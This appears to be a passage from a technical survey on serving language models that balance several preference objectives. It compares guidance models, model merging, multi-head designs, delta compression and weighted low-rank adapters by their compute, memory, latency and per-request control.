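*Merge and Guide* mentions an earlier version of this idea from 2021, which uses the logits of an "anti-expert", a model of the kind of text the developer wants to avoid. Among later versions, *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) uses the same difference between a small tuned and a small untuned model, but to rank candidate continuations instead of changing the large model's logits. PARM, a 2025 method described in *MATO*, replaces the separate guidance models with a single one that covers several preferences.

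Other systems use an ordinary reward model as the guide. It gives one score per text, so the server has to run it on every candidate token being compared. *Merge and Guide* puts the extra computation at nearly k times for k candidates. Scoring less often reduces this work. Shen and colleagues generate five candidates for the next step of a solution, such as a paragraph of a mathematical argument, and use a reward model to choose one. On 50 mathematics problems, decoding took 39 seconds with the reward model and 10 seconds when the system chose a candidate at random. The guided version took 165 seconds when the cache was not kept from one step to the next.

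### Merging the guidance models

With one guidance model per objective, the cost still grows with the number of objectives. *Merge and Guide* therefore averages the parameters of the guidance models and uses the resulting model to steer the main one. Two kinds of guide are possible. An *explicit* guide is a network trained to predict, for every possible next token, the reward of the finished answer. It scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, which avoids a separate run for each candidate. An *implicit* guide is the difference between a tuned and an untuned model, as in proxy tuning. Explicit guides took 22 GPU hours each to train, while the implicit ones reused models that the method had already produced. In both cases, the server multiplies each token's probability under the main model by

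exp(γ × guide's score for the token)

where γ sets the strength of the guidance.

*Merge and Guide* builds a new main model for each set of preference weights by merging models. The paper argues that guidance can only choose among tokens that are plausible under the main model, so a fixed main model suits some preferences and not others. In its summarisation experiment, changing the guidance strength on a fixed model changed the results only within a narrow range.

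Bone Soup is a variant of merging that trains each copy of the model on a blend of rewards instead of a single one. One copy might train on 0.7 times the helpfulness reward plus 0.3 times the harmlessness reward, and the other on the reverse. The method then sets the merging coefficients so that the blends add up to the user's preference weights. A user who asks for 0.7 and 0.3 gets the first copy unchanged, while a user who asks for 0.9 and 0.1 gets 1.5 times the first copy minus 0.5 times the second. In a toy problem with two parameters, the best setting for equal preference weights was (2, −0.6). Averaging copies trained on blends gave (2, −0.58), which is closer to the best setting than the (2, 0) from averaging copies trained on single rewards.

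Let k₁ be the compute needed for a pass through the main model, k the compute needed for a pass through a guidance model, and M the number of objectives. The compute per token is then proportional to the following.

| Guide | Separate guides | Merged guide |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | k₁ + Mk | k₁ + k |
| Implicit | k₁ + 2Mk | k₁ + 2k |

The entry for separate implicit guides counts the untuned model once per objective. All the objectives use the same untuned model, so a server could run it once and reduce the total to k₁ + (M + 1)k.

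In timing tests on Llama 2 7B, the merged main model without guidance was fastest. MOD and the merged explicit guide came next, the merged implicit guide took about as long as MOD, and the separate guides were slowest. Merging the guides nearly halved the runtime, but a merged guide is not always faster than an ordinary mixture such as MOD. When all models are the same size, decoding takes two passes per token with a merged explicit guide and three with a merged implicit one. MOD needs M passes, one per objective, so the explicit guide saves passes only with three or more objectives, and the implicit guide only with four or more.

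*Merge and Guide* compares the quality of results using *hypervolume*. Each set of preference weights gives one point in a space with one axis per reward. The hypervolume is the size of the region containing every combination of rewards that at least one of these points matches or exceeds on all axes. Larger values are better, but they are comparable only within one pair of objectives.

| Objectives | Guide | No guidance | Separate guides | Merged guide |
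|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | Explicit | 6.873 | 7.175 | 7.036 |
| Helpful, harmless | Implicit | 6.873 | 7.118 | 7.168 |
| Helpful, humorous | Explicit | 9.457 | 10.952 | 10.088 |
| Helpful, humorous | Implicit | 9.457 | 9.647 | 9.654 |
| Faithful, good summary | Explicit | 2.563 | 2.582 | 2.501 |
| Faithful, good summary | Implicit | 2.563 | 2.636 | 2.724 |

The merged implicit guide matched or beat the separate guides on all three pairs. The merged explicit guide trailed them on all three, by 1.9%, 7.9% and 3.1%. For summaries, the merged explicit guide did worse than no guidance at all, so the second pass brought no benefit. The largest improvement over no guidance, almost 16%, came from separate explicit guides on the helpful and humorous pair, and merging those guides lost more than half of that improvement.

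Part of the implicit guide's success comes from the merging recipe. The figures in the table also use Bone Soup for the guide. With plain averaging instead, the merged implicit guide scored 7.022, 9.614 and 2.676, slightly below the separate guides on the first two pairs and slightly above them on the third. Many of these differences are around 1% or less, too small to rank the methods firmly.

The larger drawback is reduced per-request control. Both the main model and the guide depend on the preference weights, so a user with different preferences needs a different pair of merged models. Requests with different settings therefore cannot share the same parameters in a batch, although they can with an ordinary mixture. A server could restore per-request control by keeping the guides separate and the main model fixed, but it would lose the benefits of merging.

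### Several output layers on one model

Shen and colleagues give a single network one output layer, or head, per objective. The heads start as slightly perturbed copies of the original output layer. Training uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with each pair labelled for one objective. Each pair updates both the shared network and the head for its objective, so the shared network learns from all the objectives at once.

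Sharing the network avoids nearly all the extra memory and computation of running several models, since there is one cache and one pass through the main layers. Adding a second head to a 7-billion-parameter model raised memory use by 7.1%, from 14.57 to 15.61 GB, at a batch size of 1. Average latency rose by 13.0%, from 9.26 to 10.46 seconds, but throughput fell only from 67.0 to 66.7 tokens per second. Most of the added latency seems to come from longer answers, since multiplying latency by throughput gives roughly 620 tokens per answer with one head and 700 with two. The second head itself slows each token by less than 1%.

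Each request can set its own preference weights, but the weights have little effect. In the mathematics experiment, one head was trained for accuracy and the other for engaging explanations. Using only the accuracy head gave 73.5% accuracy and an engagement score of 0.867, while using only the engagement head gave 72.7% and 0.884. The model scored 71.1% and 0.501 before this training, so nearly all of the improvement in engagement appeared with either head.

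The narrow range is to be expected, because the heads are linear and all take the same internal numbers as input, so they cannot separate objectives that call for different reasoning earlier in the network. Shen and colleagues present the small losses on the other objective as an advantage, which they are for a developer who wants one model that does well on everything, but the same result is a limitation for a developer who wants users to choose between clearly different behaviours. The design also requires training on all the objectives together, so it cannot combine models that a developer already has.

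### Mixing to find a setting, then training one model

Runtime mixing can also serve as a tool for development and never reach the users. Decoding-time realignment (DeRa), the method that Liu and colleagues developed for blending a trained model with its starting model, was designed partly for this purpose. Choosing β, the price of drifting from the starting model, normally means training a new model for every value. DeRa mixes the two existing models instead:

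p(t) ∝ p_start(t)^(1−λ) × p_trained(t)^λ

Replacing p_trained with the formula for a penalised model gives p_start × exp(λr/β), the model that training with a penalty of β/λ would have produced. For example, λ = 0.5 corresponds to training with twice the penalty. A developer can try many values of λ on a set of test prompts, choose the best and train one model at the matching penalty. That single model costs no more to run than any other.

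The same procedure works for preference weights. Suppose a developer has three objectives and wants to compare 20 sets of weights. Training a model for each set would take 20 runs. Runtime mixing takes three runs to train the objective-specific models and one to train the final model on the chosen combination of rewards. The slow mixture runs only on the test prompts, where latency hardly matters.

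The search's reliability depends on how closely the mixture matches the retrained model, and in Liu and colleagues' stricter test the match weakened for values of λ above 1. The developer should therefore test the final model again, and perhaps its nearest alternatives. The balance can't be adjusted per request after deployment, so this approach suits products in which all users get the same balance.

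### Costs and remaining control compared

In the table, M is the number of objectives and n is the number of tokens in a drafted block. Models are assumed to be the same size, except in the row for small guides. Cache counts are per conversation.

| Method | Passes per token | Parameters in memory | Caches | Per-request control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | M | M models | M | Full |
| Adapters as batch rows | M rows in one batched pass | One base and M adapters | M | Full |
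| Instructions as batch rows | M + 2 rows in one batched pass | One model | M + 2 | User sets the starting balance, which then shifts during the answer |
| Drafting and checking, including SAFE | At least 1 for the drafter and 1/n for each other model | M models | M | Full, if the check uses the weighted product |
| Small guidance models | 1 large and M + 1 small | One large and M + 1 small models | M + 2 | Full, within the limits of the small models' judgement |
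| Merged main model and merged guide | 2 (explicit) or 3 (implicit) | 2 or 3 models per setting | 2 or 3 | Only by building or storing new merged models |
| Several output heads | 1 | One model and M − 1 extra heads | 1 | Full in principle, narrow in the published tests |
| Mixing during development only | 1 | One model | 1 | None |

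## Serving merged models at several preference settings

A developer who is happy with one balance between the objectives can merge the models once and serve the result like any other model. The server holds one set of parameters, keeps one cache per conversation and makes one pass per token. In the earlier example of 8-billion-parameter models on an 80 GB accelerator, the server can handle 244 requests at a time and generate about 10,200 tokens per second, however many models were merged.

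A server needs extra resources when its requests use different preference weights. It needs the most for fully fine-tuned models, because training may have changed every parameter. Low-rank adapters leave the shared base intact, so they can be served with fewer resources.

### One merge before release

Averaging models is quick compared with training them. *MergePipe* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports timings from a server without accelerators that read the models from solid-state drives. Averaging two 8-billion-parameter Llama models took 31 seconds, four took 37 seconds and twenty took about six minutes. The arithmetic is light, so most of the time is spent reading files. MergePipe's own method speeds up large merges by reading only selected parts of each model, but an exact weighted average requires reading every model in full.

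Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025) describes how the company used merging in a released language model. Separate teams started from the same instruction-following model and trained experts in areas such as code, mathematics and safety. Cohere averaged the experts after supervised fine-tuning, trained a second set of experts from the result on preference data, and averaged those too. It chose the averaging coefficients by manual search, raising an expert's coefficient when a candidate merge did badly in that expert's area and trying small changes around the best candidate so far. More complicated merging rules brought no significant improvement.

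Cohere then trained the merged model further in a stage it calls polishing, which it reports had the biggest effect on the model's ability to respond safely and helpfully. The balance was therefore final before release and came partly from this training. Averaging the experts again with other coefficients would not give a customer the same product with a different balance, because the new merge would lack the polishing. Enterprise customers do get some control, since instructions at the start of a conversation can select a "contextual" or a "strict" safety mode.

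Wang and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 as other models whose developers used merging, again during development.

### One stored copy per setting

The simplest way to offer a choice is to merge in advance for every setting on a grid. If preference weights move in steps of 0.1, each setting hands out ten units of 0.1 among the objectives. For M objectives and k units, the number of ways to do this is

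(k + M − 1)! / (k! × (M − 1)!)

Ten units of preference weight can be divided among three objectives in 12! / (10! × 2!) = 66 ways. The table gives the storage needed at 16 GB per merged model.

| Objectives | Settings in steps of 0.1 | Storage | Settings in steps of 0.05 | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.2 TB | 21 | 0.3 TB |
| 3 | 66 | 1.1 TB | 231 | 3.7 TB |
| 4 | 286 | 4.6 TB | 1,771 | 28 TB |
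| 5 | 1,001 | 16 TB | 10,626 | 170 TB |

Storage is hardly an obstacle for two or three objectives. *DeltaZip* (Yao, Hu and Klimovic, 2023) tested a system for serving many fine-tuned models on servers with 2 TB of main memory each, enough to hold all 66 copies without using a disk. The grid becomes impractical with five objectives and fine steps, although users probably could not tell thousands of settings apart.

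Testing the settings is harder than storing them. Cohere used 500 metrics while developing Command A, and in its report it describes evaluation as the bottleneck because merging takes so little compute. With 66 settings, there are 66 models to test. Testing only a few and assuming the others fall in between is risky, because Cohere found that raising an expert's coefficient usually improved the model in that expert's domain, but the losses in other domains were much less predictable. Any method that offers many settings, including runtime mixing, has the same problem.

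### Merging on request

The server can compute any merged model from the objective-specific models, so it does not have to store merged copies. Suppose all three objective-specific models are in accelerator memory. To build a merged model, the accelerator reads 48 GB and writes 16 GB, which takes about 19 milliseconds (ms) at 3.35 TB per second. That is less than the 32 ms needed to process a 2,000-token prompt. These four models occupy 64 GB, and the remaining 16 GB can hold about 122,000 cached tokens, far more than one conversation normally needs.

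If the sources are in the host computer's memory instead, the connection between host and accelerator limits how fast they load. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100 lists 128 GB per second for this connection (PCIe Gen5). That figure combines both directions, so a transfer to the accelerator gets at most about 64 GB per second, and moving the three sources (48 GB) takes at least 0.75 seconds. A merged copy is 16 GB and takes 0.25 seconds, which is the main reason to store merged copies in host memory. NVIDIA also connects accelerators to its Grace processor over a faster link of 900 GB per second. If that figure also combines both directions, the three sources would load in about 0.11 seconds.

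A single user on dedicated hardware can easily accept these delays. In the example, a 500-token answer takes about 2.4 seconds, so a 19 ms merge adds less than 1%. Fetching the source models from host memory adds nearly a third, but only to the first answer, because the merged model can stay loaded until the user changes the preference weights.

Changing a merged model's preference setting in the middle of a conversation also forces the server to reprocess the whole conversation with the new parameters, because the cached keys and values came from the old ones. Runtime mixing avoids this because its caches do not depend on the preference weights.

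### Why different settings cannot share a batch

Batching saves memory traffic only when requests use the same parameters. Two requests with different preference weights need different parameters in every layer, so the server has to fetch both sets, and each fetch serves fewer requests.

The table shows the effect for an accelerator that keeps several merged models in memory. As before, each model takes up 16 GB, each request holds 2,000 tokens, and there is enough traffic to fill the memory.

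| Settings in memory | Cached tokens | Requests at once | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 488,000 | 244 | 10,200 |
| 2 | 366,000 | 183 | 7,700 |
| 3 | 244,000 | 122 | 5,100 |
| 4 | 122,000 | 61 | 2,600 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A step on the full accelerator still takes about 24 ms. Each additional setting reduces output by a quarter of the original amount, and a fifth setting leaves no room for caches. The mixture of three models produced 1,700 tokens per second on the same accelerator. Serving up to four fixed settings is therefore cheaper than serving the mixture, though the mixture allows any setting.

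Merging on request performs much worse. Suppose 60 requests arrive together, each with its own preference weights and each needing 500 tokens. The accelerator has room for only the three source models and one merged model, so it handles the requests one at a time, merging a model for each. Each answer takes 19 ms for merging and about 2.4 seconds for decoding. Total output is around 200 tokens per second, a fiftieth of what the accelerator can produce when all requests share one setting, and the last user waits almost two and a half minutes for the first word. If the server instead switched requests after every token, it would have to merge before every token, and total output would fall to about 42 tokens per second.

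In the first of these two schedules, merging takes less than 1% of the time, so a faster merge would barely help. Nearly all the loss comes from running each request alone.

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem for low-rank adapters. The original proposal for switching between adapters was to add one to the base model's parameters, then subtract it before adding the next. This needs no extra copies of the model, but it prevents requests with different adapters from running together. In *A Note on LoRA*, Fomenko, Yu and colleagues (2024) report from Microsoft's experience that merging an adapter into the base model adds no latency. Even so, they rarely do it in production, except when an application is extremely sensitive to latency and the same model runs on many accelerators. A product with one fixed balance and heavy traffic fits that description well.

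### Swapping merged models in and out

An operator can also give each popular setting its own accelerator. This works if every setting gets enough requests to keep its accelerator busy, which is unlikely across a grid of 66 settings. Traffic to fine-tuned models tends to be very uneven. Yao and colleagues cite usage figures in which the base model Llama 3.1 70B processed about 1 billion tokens a day, two of its fine-tuned variants about 100 million each, and two others less than 10 million each. If preference settings followed a similar pattern, a few would justify dedicated hardware and the rest would have to take turns on shared accelerators.

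If models take turns, the server loads each one when a request for it arrives. In a small test with 12 models on two accelerators and one request every two seconds, Yao and colleagues found that loading full models from disk took a substantial part of the time, and waiting in the queue took even longer because the server could batch only requests for the same model. Optimising the storage system shortens loading but does not remove the queue, because requests for different models still cannot run together.

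### Merging models stored at low precision

Many servers store parameters at 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory, which is called quantisation. With 4 bits, each parameter can take only 16 values, and a small group of parameters usually shares a scale that sets the spacing of those values. The average of two permitted values is usually not a permitted value itself, so the server has to round the merged parameters again. Fomenko and colleagues report that merging adapters into 4-bit models loses information and often requires the operator to quantise the result again.

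Rounding can also leave a parameter unchanged when the preference weights change. In the first merging example, a parameter was 0.50 in the helpful model, 0.60 in the harmless one and 0.53 after merging at preference weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, the server stores 0.5, and it stores the same value when the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The stored value changes to 0.6 only once the harmlessness weight passes one half. Other parameters will change at other points, so the model as a whole still changes with the preference weights, but less smoothly than it would without rounding.

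How much this matters depends on the precision. In *BitDelta*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It scored 22.7% at 16 bits and 22.3% after simple rounding to 8 bits. More careful methods gave 19.5% at 4 bits and 10.8% at 2 bits. A server could therefore merge on request and round to 8 bits in the same pass with little loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, good methods choose the rounded values by running sample text through the model, which takes too long to do while a user waits. This isn't a problem for a fixed merge, because the developer quantises once and tests the result before release. *Access Sets Matter* (2026) cites research from the same year on calibrating and quantising models after a merge.

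### Storing only the differences

A server can save storage on fine-tuned copies of one model, even when training has changed every parameter, because the copies have much in common. It stores the starting model once, plus the difference Δ_i = θ_i − θ_start for each copy. These differences are small and can be heavily compressed with little loss. If compression shrinks each one to a fraction ρ of a full model, K copies need (1 + ρK) times the storage of one model instead of K times, as *D-QRELO* (2026) sets out.

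BitDelta reduces ρ to below one tenth. For each large matrix in the model, it keeps only a single scale and the sign of each difference, which takes one bit. The scale starts as the average absolute value of the differences. For example, differences of 0.02, −0.01, 0.03 and −0.02 become 0.02, −0.02, 0.02 and −0.02. A short training run on generic text then adjusts the scales so that the compressed model's logits match the original's. For Llama 2 7B, a 1.24 GB difference replaces a 13.48 GB copy.

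The loss in quality is modest. The 7-billion-parameter chat model's score fell from 22.7% to 20.2% on GSM8K and from 6.56 to 6.47 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The 70-billion version's score rose slightly on GSM8K and fell slightly on MT-Bench. The method also avoids re-quantising, because the server can quantise the starting model only once. With a 4-bit starting model and the same one-bit difference, the GSM8K score was 19.9%.

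DeltaZip uses a different form of compression. It sets at least two of every four neighbouring differences to zero and stores the others at 4 or 2 bits, a pattern that recent accelerators can process quickly. Both systems then split the calculation in each layer:

(θ_start + Δ_i) x = θ_start x + Δ_i x

where x stands for the numbers entering the layer. The first term uses the same parameters for every request, so requests for different models can share a batch after all. Only the second term differs between models, and its parameters are small enough to fetch cheaply.

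Yao and colleagues found that DeltaZip, serving 32 variants of a 13-billion-parameter model, had 2 to 12 times the throughput of a server that swapped full models in and out. The gain was smallest when traffic was heavy and spread evenly over the variants, because DeltaZip does not speed up prefill. In the BitDelta tests, each user had a different 7-billion-parameter model. With 16 or more users, latency per user was more than 10 times lower than with separate full models, though this figure relies partly on projections because the full models no longer fit in memory. With a single user, the split calculation was slower than running the full model directly. Yao and colleagues advise against DeltaZip when there are only a few models and they all fit in memory.

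Later work mostly tries to lose less quality at the same size. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) reports a closer approximation with negligible overhead, and D-QRELO adds a low-rank correction to the quantised difference and needs no sample text. *Dynamic Base Model Shift for Delta Compression* (2025) reports significant losses at extreme compression ratios and tries to reduce them by first adjusting the base model to each task. *ZipLLM* (2025) avoids any loss by recording exactly which bits differ between two models, but it is designed to save storage, not to speed up serving.

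### From stored differences to per-request control

A server could use these systems to hold all 66 merged models as compressed differences. At the sizes reported for Llama 2 7B, they would take up about 95 GB instead of 890 GB. But it needs only three differences, one per objective. Since the preference weights sum to 1, the merged model's calculation in each layer is

θ_merged x = θ_start x + w₁(Δ₁x) + w₂(Δ₂x) + w₃(Δ₃x)

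The server can compute the four products for the whole batch and then apply each request's preference weights. Every request gets its own merged model without having to run alone. The starting model and three differences take up 17.2 GB, compared with 40.4 GB for three full models. On an 80 GB accelerator, this leaves 94% of the cache space that a single model would leave. Each conversation needs one cache, instead of the three needed for runtime mixing.

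One-bit differences take up little memory, but they add a lot of arithmetic because each has as many entries as the matrix it modifies. Three of them bring the number of multiplications to about four times that of a single model. This may barely slow decoding while memory traffic is the limit, but prefill would take up to four times as long, which is worse than running three separate models. Setting half the entries to zero, as DeltaZip does, would reduce the factor to about two and a half on hardware that skips the zeros.

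No published test of BitDelta or DeltaZip covers this use. Both apply one model's difference to each request. In one BitDelta experiment, Liu and colleagues added several one-bit differences to the same base, but they did so to approximate a single model more closely. The calculation would be much the same with one difference per objective, but the effect of compression on the balance between objectives is unknown. An error of a few points could matter if two settings are only a few points apart.

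Low-rank adapters allow the same weighted sum with far less arithmetic, provided the developer trains the models as adapters from the start. Converting a fully fine-tuned model afterwards works poorly. In the BitDelta tests, a low-rank approximation of the difference between the chat model and its base model scored 11.8% on GSM8K, lower than the base model's 13.6%. The one-bit version, which used the same amount of memory, scored 20.2%.

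## Setting preference weights per request with low-rank adapters

With low-rank adapters, the difference between an objective-specific model and its base is a product of two thin matrices, B_i A_i, in each layer. A_i turns the layer's input x into a short list of r numbers, where r is the adapter's rank, and B_i expands this list to full length again. With three adapters on a base matrix W, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, the server can compute the layer as

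output = Wx + w₁B₁(A₁x) + w₂B₂(A₂x) + w₃B₃(A₃x)

and read the preference weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ from the request.

Suppose one user asks for preference weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another asks for 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The server multiplies each of a user's three short lists by the matching preference weight before it applies the B matrices. The other steps are the same for both users, so the two requests can share a batch.

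### Why this equals a merged model

The objective-specific model i has the matrix W + B_i A_i in this layer. Averaging the three models' matrices gives

w₁(W + B₁A₁) + w₂(W + B₂A₂) + w₃(W + B₃A₃) = W + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂ + w₃B₃A₃

because the preference weights sum to 1, so W appears exactly once. Multiplying the right-hand side by x gives the server's formula. The same holds in every layer, so the whole network makes the same predictions as the merged model, apart from rounding errors. The result is a merge and not a runtime mixture, so its quality depends on how well the objective-specific models merge.

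If the preference weights do not sum to 1, the two sides differ because averaging full models also scales W, while the adapter formula always includes W once. With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the adapter formula would add one and a half adapters' worth of change to the unscaled base model.

The proof requires averaging the products B_i A_i. A program that averages adapter files matrix by matrix does something else, because it averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately. For two adapters, this gives

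(w₁B₁ + w₂B₂)(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂) = w₁²B₁A₁ + w₂²B₂A₂ + w₁w₂(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

At equal preference weights, each adapter's own product counts for a quarter instead of a half. The rest consists of cross terms, which combine matrices that were never trained together. The correct merge minus this shortcut is

w₁w₂(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

so the error disappears if the two adapters share either matrix, and it grows as both pairs move apart.

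If the matrices are replaced by single numbers, with A₁ = 2, B₁ = 3, A₂ = 4 and B₂ = 1, the products are 6 and 4, which average to 5. Averaging A and B separately and then multiplying gives 3 × 2 = 6. Separate averaging can also cause the sign-flip failure from the first section, which averaging the products avoids within each adapter. Training normally starts from a random A and a B of zero, so two adapters that start with different random A matrices can end up with very different A matrices even if they learn similar things.

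Many implementations also multiply each adapter by a fixed scale, which developers choose before training. If the scales differ, the server must include them in the sum.

### Added arithmetic and memory

On a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, an adapter of rank r adds 2 × 4,096 × r multiplications per token to the base matrix's 16.8 million.

| Rank | Multiplications for three adapters | Share of the base layer's |
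|---|---|---|
| 16 | 393,216 | 2.3% |
| 64 | 1,572,864 | 9.4% |
| 256 | 6,291,456 | 37.5% |

Applying the preference weights adds only 192 multiplications per token at rank 64. Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, so prefill should take about a tenth longer at that rank. It should take three times as long with a mixture of three models, and up to four times as long with three one-bit differences.

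The adapters take up little memory. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) puts a typical adapter at 1% to 2% of the model's size. In the running example of an 8-billion-parameter model on an 80 GB accelerator, three adapters at 2% each take up about 1 GB. That leaves room for about 481,000 cached tokens, compared with 488,000 for the model alone. If the adapters added no delay, a full accelerator would generate about 10,000 tokens per second.

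### Why the measured overhead is larger

For a single user, an adapter adds a much longer delay than its extra arithmetic would explain. By the count above, one rank-64 adapter adds about 3% to the arithmetic of a square layer. In version 0.28 of the vLLM engine, *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) found that such an adapter added 42% to the time a layer took to process one token on NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, and 55% on the H200.

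The difference comes from how the accelerator schedules operations. vLLM runs the adapter as separate small programs after the main multiplication. One program computes Ax. The next multiplies the result by B, reads the layer's output from memory, adds the product to it and writes the sum back. Each program waits for the one before it. On the H100, this sequence takes about 13 microseconds per base matrix, although reading A and B takes only about one microsecond.

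An adapter adds proportionally more latency when the base model is stored at lower precision, because the main multiplication speeds up but the adapter's chain of operations does not. On a newer Blackwell accelerator, one adapter raised the latency of an 8-billion-parameter model by 16% with a 16-bit base, 26% with an 8-bit base and 43% with a 4-bit base. Operators may still prefer separate adapters on a low-precision base, because merging would mean rounding the parameters again. Keeping the adapters separate at 16 bits lets even small changes in the preference weights take effect.

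EpiLoRA, a plugin for vLLM, avoids most of the delay by running the adapter's work alongside the main multiplication, which uses the adapter's result only when it writes its output. EpiLoRA starts Ax first, then runs the main multiplication in parallel and adds B(Ax) while writing the output. On the H100 and H200, this cut the time the adapter adds to each layer from 53–57 microseconds to 10–12. The table gives the time per token for one request with one adapter.

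| Accelerator | Model | vLLM | EpiLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Qwen3-8B | 6.02 ms | 4.81 ms |
| H200 | Qwen3-8B | 5.94 ms | 4.51 ms |
| H200 | Qwen2.5-72B | 28.00 ms | 26.80 ms |
| L40S | Qwen3-8B | 14.05 ms | 13.95 ms |

The improvement is small for the 72-billion-parameter model because there was less overhead to remove. Base layers grow with the square of their width, while adapters grow only in proportion to it. Even with EpiLoRA, generation on the H100 was 9% to 14% slower than without an adapter.

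A busy server gains less from EpiLoRA, whose reordering applies only when a step processes up to 32 tokens. In tests with 32 different adapters and larger batches, throughput was 5% to 9% higher than vLLM's on seven of nine combinations of accelerator and model. But the adapter's overhead also matters less on a busy server. In a profile of the H100 with one request, the adapter added 1.9 ms per token in vLLM and 0.4 ms with EpiLoRA. If the delay stayed at 1.9 ms, it would lengthen the 24 ms step of a full accelerator by 8%.

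All of these tests applied one adapter to each request. Three weighted adapters don't have to take three times as long, because the server can stack the three A matrices into one tall matrix and place the three B matrices side by side. The chain then has the same number of programs, but each does more computation. For rank-64 adapters, the stack has rank 192, above the ranks of 16 to 128 that Tran and Yu tested.

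The closest latency measurement is for HoE, a system that applies several weighted adapters at once. *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Llama 2 7B with three objectives. HoE's latency was 1.23 ± 0.2 times that of a single model, compared with 3.10 ± 0.3 times for runtime mixing with MOD. The HoE figure includes the small networks that choose the adapters, so a plain weighted sum could be slightly faster.

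### Support in serving engines

The first servers for large numbers of adapters were built to run many customers' adapters on one base model, not to set preference weights per request. S-LoRA (Sheng et al., 2023) stores adapters and key-value caches in a shared memory pool, so it can serve thousands of adapters. LoRAX, an open-source server from the same year, loads each adapter when a request names it.

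Fomenko and colleagues describe a Microsoft design that comes closer to supporting preference weights. For each base layer, the server stacks the matrices of all the adapters and multiplies the stack by a routing mask, a table with one row per request and one column per adapter. A row of (0, 1, 0) selects only the second adapter. A row of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) would give the weighted sum of all three.

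Fomenko and colleagues do not discuss fractional mask entries. Supporting them would be easy if the server's code multiplies by the mask, but code that uses the mask to skip adapters would need rewriting. The server would also have to compute every adapter with a non-zero preference weight, whereas the original design computes only one per request.

A standard text engine may not accept several weighted adapters in one request. Tran and Yu describe each request in vLLM as using one of the adapters in memory. An operator can get exactly the same output by combining the three adapters into one, whose A matrix stacks A₁, A₂ and A₃ and whose B matrix places w₁B₁, w₂B₂ and w₃B₃ side by side. The product of these two matrices is the weighted sum, and the engine can treat the combined adapter as an ordinary one if it accepts the higher rank.

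The drawback is that every setting needs its own combined adapter, although all of them contain the same matrices in different proportions. Adapters for the 66 settings in the earlier grid, at about 1 GB each, would take up about 63 GB. They would fit easily in the host computer's memory, but only the popular ones could stay on the accelerator. Requests with different settings can still share a batch, so this is better than swapping merged models of 16 GB each.

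Some commercial image generation services use weighted adapters in production. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 68,195 records from Alibaba's commercial image service, covering 24 days in late 2024. Of these, 77.7% used no adapter, 20.7% used one and 1.6% used several, up to six. Each adapter had its own scale, which plays the same role as a preference weight, but the scales do not have to sum to 1.

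Requests without an adapter took 23.6 seconds on average. Requests with one took 39.2 seconds (66.1% longer), those with two took 40.4 seconds, and those with three took 44.7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to loading the first adapter and merging it into the base model. But loading took only 4.4 seconds on average, less than a third of the 15.6-second difference between requests with no adapter and those with one. The records also come from ordinary traffic, not a controlled test, so requests with adapters may have used slower base models or asked for more demanding images.

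The timings are a poor guide to the overhead of a text server that offers three objectives. The image service had 874 adapters, half of which appeared five times or fewer, so it often had to load one. A text server with three adapters can keep them all in memory and never merge them into the base. Its overhead comes from the small programs that run at every token. The 1.6% is also a poor guide to demand, because people choose image adapters for a particular look rather than to balance conflicting objectives.

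### Prompt caching

Many applications begin every conversation with the same long instructions, called a system prompt. Engines compute the prompt's keys and values once and reuse them for later requests. With weighted adapters, as with any merged model, those keys and values depend on the preference weights, so the server has to process the system prompt again for each new setting.

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a page in the engine's documentation, explains how the engine decides whether it can reuse cached entries. It divides the text into blocks and labels each with a hash, a short code computed from the block's tokens, the label of the block before it and any other relevant details. These details include the adapter's identifier, so vLLM does not reuse one adapter's entries for another. The page does not mention preference weights, and a developer who adds weighted adapters would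 have to include them in the label. If the label listed only the three adapters, a request at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) could pick up entries computed for (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and the answer would follow neither setting properly.

vLLM already has a feature that could prevent this. A request can carry a *cache salt*, a value that becomes part of the first block's label and so affects all the later ones. Its purpose is to stop users from finding out what others have cached, but an operator could use the preference weights as the salt. The workaround with combined adapters needs no salt, because each setting has its own adapter identifier.

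Runtime mixing does not have this problem, because one cached prompt per model serves every setting.

In the running example, a 2,000-token system prompt takes at least 32 ms to process and 262 MB to store. Storing it for all 66 settings of the grid would take 17 GB, more than a quarter of the cache space. Mixing three models requires only three stored prompts, or less than 0.8 GB, however many settings there are. Rounding each request's preference weights to the nearest tenth limits the number of versions. If users can choose any values, the server may hardly ever reuse a stored prompt.

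For short conversations, this can outweigh the memory advantage of merging. Suppose each conversation adds 500 tokens to the 2,000-token prompt, and every user has different preference weights. With weighted adapters, each conversation needs cache space for all 2,500 tokens, so about 190 conversations fit on the accelerator. If the server instead runs the adapters as separate branches and mixes their logits, all conversations share one copy of the prompt cache per adapter. Each conversation then adds only three caches of 500 tokens, so about 315 fit. With M objectives and a shared prompt of P tokens, mixing needs less cache space when each conversation adds fewer than about P / (M − 1) tokens. Separate branches still generate text more slowly, because each new token takes three rows of the batch and each row must read the cached prompt.

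### Training adapters to work together

So far, each adapter has come from its own training run, so training never covers the preference settings in between, and a blend of two good adapters is not guaranteed to be good. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to *Rewarded soups* and instead trains a single adapter over the whole range of preferences.

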